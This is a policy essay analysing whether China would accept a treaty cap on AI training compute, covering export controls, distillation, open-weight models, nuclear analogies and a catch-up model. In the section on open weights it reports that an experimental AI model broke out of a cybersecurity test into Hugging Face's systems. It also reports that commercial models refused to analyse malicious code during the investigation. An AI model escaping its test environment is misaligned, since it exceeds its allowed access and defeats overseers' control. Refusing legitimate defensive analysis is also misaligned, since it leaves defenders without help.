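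The China specialist Matt Sheehan reads the remark about national security as a dig at the United States. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026), he connects the phrase about injustice with China's official history, in which the country missed the industrial revolution and foreign powers then exploited its weakness. A government that tells its history this way would probably distrust a treaty that fixed the ranking of countries partway through another technological revolution.

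Xi was more guarded about openness than some listeners thought. Sheehan points out that he endorsed open source in a single line, close to China's 2023 wording, and ended by calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati says this was Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She doubts it shows that he shares the worries of Western safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean the state's hold over a technology.

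MIRI collected friendlier statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Yi Zeng, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, signed a public call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI wants a halt and so had reason to choose encouraging examples, but none of the official statements it quotes proposes a limit on training compute.

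When Chinese writers discuss limits on compute, they usually mean American limits on chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a leaked plan that the US government withdrew that March. Foreign buyers of up to about 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have faced fairly light rules, and larger buyers would have needed approval in advance. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer would also have had to invest in American AI, and its government would have had to give security assurances. The Fudan analysis concludes that the United States is making itself the gatekeeper of AI, and that ceilings on chip sales could keep other countries "in a long-term follower position". This is close to the charge that a compute cap would freeze the American lead, although a cap binding both countries would limit the United States too.

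Officials make the same complaint in more general terms. In his August *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources (Sun, 2026). The Chinese government had likewise complained of a "nuclear monopoly" in 1964.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University reject the nuclear comparison itself. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), they argue that AI spreads more like solar power than like nuclear technology, because it develops through open collaboration and is valuable only when people use it widely. They expect nuclear-style controls to widen the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't. They also see less common ground between the rivals in AI. The nuclear powers competed but all wanted to stop further states from getting the bomb, while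 nobody has agreed on an equivalent danger threshold for AI.

A proposal for a shared cap would also suffer because China has so far experienced compute limits as something the United States imposes on it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how the idea of governing AI through compute began as a way to prevent misuse by anyone, before American officials turned it into a means of slowing China. Its author, who has taken part in talks with Chinese safety experts, blames these controls for blocking an international agreement on AI safety. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says American export controls and investment at home together aim to "push China back as far as possible".

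### The dialogue and the two camps

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

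On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A cap is therefore a long way off. But the talks began alongside tariff negotiations, which could make it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on another issue, such as chips.

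India, which objected in 1996 that the test ban suited the nuclear powers, has joined Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines and Israel in signing Pax Silica, an American-led framework for cooperation on AI supply chains. Fortune (2026) quotes a consultant who sees China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as the answer to Pax Silica. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Neither grouping is about limiting the training of AI models, so India's signature is poor evidence of how it would respond to a cap. India could want American chips and still object to a treaty it had no part in writing.

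### The argument that suspicion should weaken

One argument that copying should reassure China is that AI capability spreads within months, so a cap cannot hold a follower back for long, and the follower therefore loses little by accepting one.

The evidence for rapid spread is good. On public measurements, the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by three to ten months. On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry boasted of the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

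China would also start from a much better position than India had in 1996. Its companies have already trained models above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If owners could keep their existing models, China would enter the agreement with models a few months behind the American ones, whereas by 1996 India had conducted one nuclear test and the United States 1,030. China's own situation in 1996 is a closer match, and China signed the test ban that year.

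A smaller gap may already have made Beijing more willing to discuss limits. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and that they give it more attention now that those models are near the frontier.

Rapid spread today doesn't show that a cap would be harmless to a trailing power. Researchers measured lags of a few months while Chinese companies were free to train larger models every few months. A cap would end that, so those lags are not evidence that a follower would catch up as quickly under one. In the earlier example, where the leader's best model took ten times the permitted compute, a follower that relied on better methods needed 2.1 years to match it. The leader's progress would also slow, so the follower wouldn't fall behind as fast in the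 meantime.

A model cannot spread through publication or distillation while only its own laboratory can use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed model at release. If the closed model had been held back for 114 days before release and Kimi for 30, as in the earlier comparison of Fable 5 and Ergo, the two laboratories would be 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days apart, or nearly five months instead of two. A Chinese negotiator would have to guess what American laboratories had finished by the signing date.

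The agreement might also end the copying, because American politicians would be unlikely to accept a cap that let Chinese companies keep training on Claude's answers. Anthropic reported that it had cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99% even without a treaty, so China would be relying on access that its rival was trying to take away.

Theft is an even worse basis for a national plan. Officials can't know in advance whether an operation will succeed or whether the stolen model will contain hidden faults. They can't mention theft in negotiations either. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies rely on distillation or steal American technology, so a Chinese diplomat could hardly accept a cap because these practices will continue, or demand compensation if better security stopped them.

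A government can base its plans on open-weight models because it can download them legally and keep them. But the best ones are already Chinese, so they would do little to help China reach the American frontier.

Because models are easy to copy, China therefore has less reason to worry about falling far behind, but copying does little to prevent it from staying somewhat behind for years. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the leader can do with a small advantage. A small lead may hardly matter in software sales, but it could matter a great deal in cyberwarfare if the leader's model finds flaws a few months before anyone else's.

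### Rules against copying would hit China's strategy

A cap preserves the leader's advantage only if other rules stop followers from getting around the cap. Those rules would cover publication, distillation and research, and China depends on all three more than the United States does. Beijing's worry could then shift from the cap leaving it permanently behind to the accompanying rules taking away its means of competing.

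*Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, the one with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, would restrict more than research on better training methods. It would also restrict research on spreading training across many sites, training on consumer hardware, and making better AI chips. A country short of advanced chips needs that kind of research most.

| Rule | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
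|---|---|---|
| No publishing of advanced weights | Releases by companies such as Meta and Amazon | Its main way of winning foreign users |
| No training on a rival's outputs | Small, though some American companies train on Chinese models | A quick start in skills where American models lead |
| No research on better training methods | Its developers' growing lead in methods | Its main way of making up for fewer chips |
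| No research on better AI chips | Faster chips from Nvidia | Huawei's chance to catch up with Nvidia |

A cap would hurt the United States by denying its companies the chance to build on their lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised investors much better models. But a freeze on chip research would leave Nvidia with the best designs and Huawei's output at a small fraction of Nvidia's.

A publication ban would harm China partly by reducing its diplomatic influence. Open models have put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the China scholar Graham Webster suggests that people who build on this technology may come to see China more favourably and buy other Chinese services. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a once-in-a-generation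 chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. China would lose much of this if it could no longer publish its best models, even if the American lead did not grow.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Something similar happened to India. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978.

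The group restricted what its members would sell but not their own weapons, so it hurt countries that wanted to buy, including for civil power stations. India already objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep the bomb. Now it could also complain that a group it did not belong to was denying it reactors and fuel. Indian engineers learned to build more of the equipment themselves, and India tested again in 1998. In 2008 the group made an exception so its members could sell India civil nuclear technology.

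This supports the idea that controls on spread create a grievance separate from any complaint about a freeze. But India was a customer in the nuclear market, while China is the largest source of advanced open-weight AI models. A suppliers' group for AI could not work without China, and China might welcome one that it helped to run. The Soviet Union joined the London talks during the Cold War because it, too, wanted fewer nuclear states. China joined the nuclear suppliers' group in 2004 and later opposed India's application for membership.

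Such a group could form only if Washington and Beijing feared the same thing, and Su and Jia doubt that they do. Hacking is the most likely shared fear, since a criminal who downloads a capable model can use it to attack either country. In August, Sun mentioned reports that some models can attack critical infrastructure, and called on countries to work together against misuse.

### Would China restrict publication anyway?

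China would give up much less under a treaty limit on publication if it were about to stop publishing its best models anyway. Announcement No. 48 is a partial step towards export controls on those models. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China may come to find the most advanced models too dangerous to release, as the United States did (Shen 2026). Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

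Webster infers that Chinese officials found the risk of publishing weights acceptable, because the government can block any Chinese company's release and it allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need hardware that costs millions of dollars. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change their minds.

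But even if China wanted stricter rules, it would have reasons to keep them out of a treaty. It can loosen its own rules when a company needs foreign customers and tighten them in a trade dispute. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so. A treaty would take this choice away and let American inspectors check compliance. The draft controls also exempt models that companies have already published, so they are much weaker than what a durable cap would need. Having its own release controls would make China less hostile to a publication limit, but it probably wouldn't accept one without getting something in return.

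### The leader's opposite fear

Some Americans think a cap would benefit China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this most clearly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. They claim that China wants AI arms control because it expects American courts to enforce a treaty that Chinese officials would ignore, and because it is behind and so gains when everyone else slows down. They want the United States to deny China technology and develop AI as fast as possible.

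Dodge and Hochberg base their argument about cheating mainly on history, citing German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the poor Soviet record on arms control. Those cases are a good reason to demand inspections, but weak evidence of what China plans to do. If Beijing were as keen on a cap as they believe, it would probably have proposed one by now.

If a cap restricted only large training runs, Chinese companies could catch up without cheating, by continuing to distill American models and improve their own methods. American companies would have paid for research that helped their competitors catch up. They already face a mild version of this problem. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that cheap Chinese open models undercut American AI services and reduce the leverage the United States would otherwise have as a supplier to the world.

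A follower that copies the leader's models will usually catch up over time, but it would overtake the leader only if it also trained in secret or found better methods. Whether losing its lead would be a disaster for the leader depends on how dangerous it thinks further progress would be. Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which argues that China should also want a well-enforced treaty because everyone else would have to stop. This answers the fear that China would race ahead while America paused, but it doesn't address copying.

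President Trump seems to share the American fear. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the country's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He evidently thinks the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. If he thought limits would freeze the leader's advantage, he should welcome them.

A cap that both sides obey can't both hold China back for many years, as China fears, and let China catch up quickly, as the United States fears. But both fears are reasonable until the agreement is written, because neither government knows what rules it will contain on copying models.

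### Countries that rely on open weights

Most countries don't train frontier models and would have little say in an agreement between the two powers. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build such models, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

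Price is only one reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. This summer an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model (Peter Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, 2026). A foreign ministry or hospital under attack might meet the same refusals.

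Trailing powers would probably care more about a publication ban than about the cap. Many of them don't have the chips for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so they would lose little by giving up the right to one. Under a publication ban, they would keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to rent better ones from American or Chinese companies. Many also have reasons to want dangerous models kept away from criminals, but they would want a say in which models count as dangerous.

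### One cap in two versions

Suppose that states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let owners keep running their existing models. The best American model took ten times that much compute. The agreement could then come in two versions:

- **Open version:** the agreement limits training runs and nothing else. Companies may publish weights, distil each other's models and improve their methods.
- **Closed version:** the agreement also bans publishing advanced weights, training on a rival's outputs, and most research on better methods.

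As in the earlier example, assume that methods improve threefold a year if research is free and 1.2-fold if most of it stops. Assume also that distillation lets a Chinese developer get the same result with a third of the compute, which fits Epoch AI's guess that it saves several times but probably not ten. If *s* is the saving from distillation and *g* the yearly improvement in methods, then

years to match the best American model = log(10 ÷ *s*) ÷ log *g*.

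The formula gives these waiting times:

| | Research is free | Most research stops |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation allowed | 1.1 years | 6.6 years |
| Distillation banned | 2.1 years | 12.6 years |

China waits about a year under the open version and more than twelve years under the closed one. Most of the difference comes from the research ban. Banning distillation adds one year if research is unrestricted, but six years if most research has stopped. An American negotiator who wants the lead to last should therefore care more about restricting research than about banning distillation, although distillation gets far more attention in Washington.

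The figures assume that nobody steals anything and that distillation works as well on a frozen model as it does now. They also leave out the American advantage in chips, which would remain under both versions. Their main use is to show who would gain and who would object:

| | Open version | Closed version |
|---|---|---|
| China | Gains, because it soon has an equally good model | Objects, because it stays behind and loses its open-model strategy |
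| United States | Objects, because others catch up with models it paid for | Keeps its lead in models, but gives up much of its research |
| Countries relying on downloads | Gain from new open models | Object, because they have to rent newer models |
| People worried about misuse | Object, because dangerous abilities keep spreading | Gain, if inspectors can enforce it |

The version of the cap that China would find easiest to sign is the one the American government would find hardest, and vice versa. The closed version would also give China a much stronger motive to steal the best American model.

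China might accept the closed version in return for concessions such as advanced chips, guaranteed access to American models, or an equal share in running the inspections. It would also want to know when the limits would end, much as India asked for a date for nuclear disarmament. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear what conditions should decide when such limits are relaxed.

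The end date matters because a short agreement would expire before China had caught up. If methods improved 1.2-fold a year, they would be about 2.5 times as efficient after five years. A new model trained at the cap would then match an old one trained with 2.5 times the permitted compute, which is still only a quarter of the compute used to train the best American model. If the limits ended then, American companies could immediately resume large training runs, with more chips and with records of their earlier runs.

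China would therefore care a great deal about who can change the limits on training. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* gives that power to a technical secretariat. If raising the limits required China's consent, it could keep American companies from resuming large training runs until it was ready to compete, which might be worth more to it than chips.
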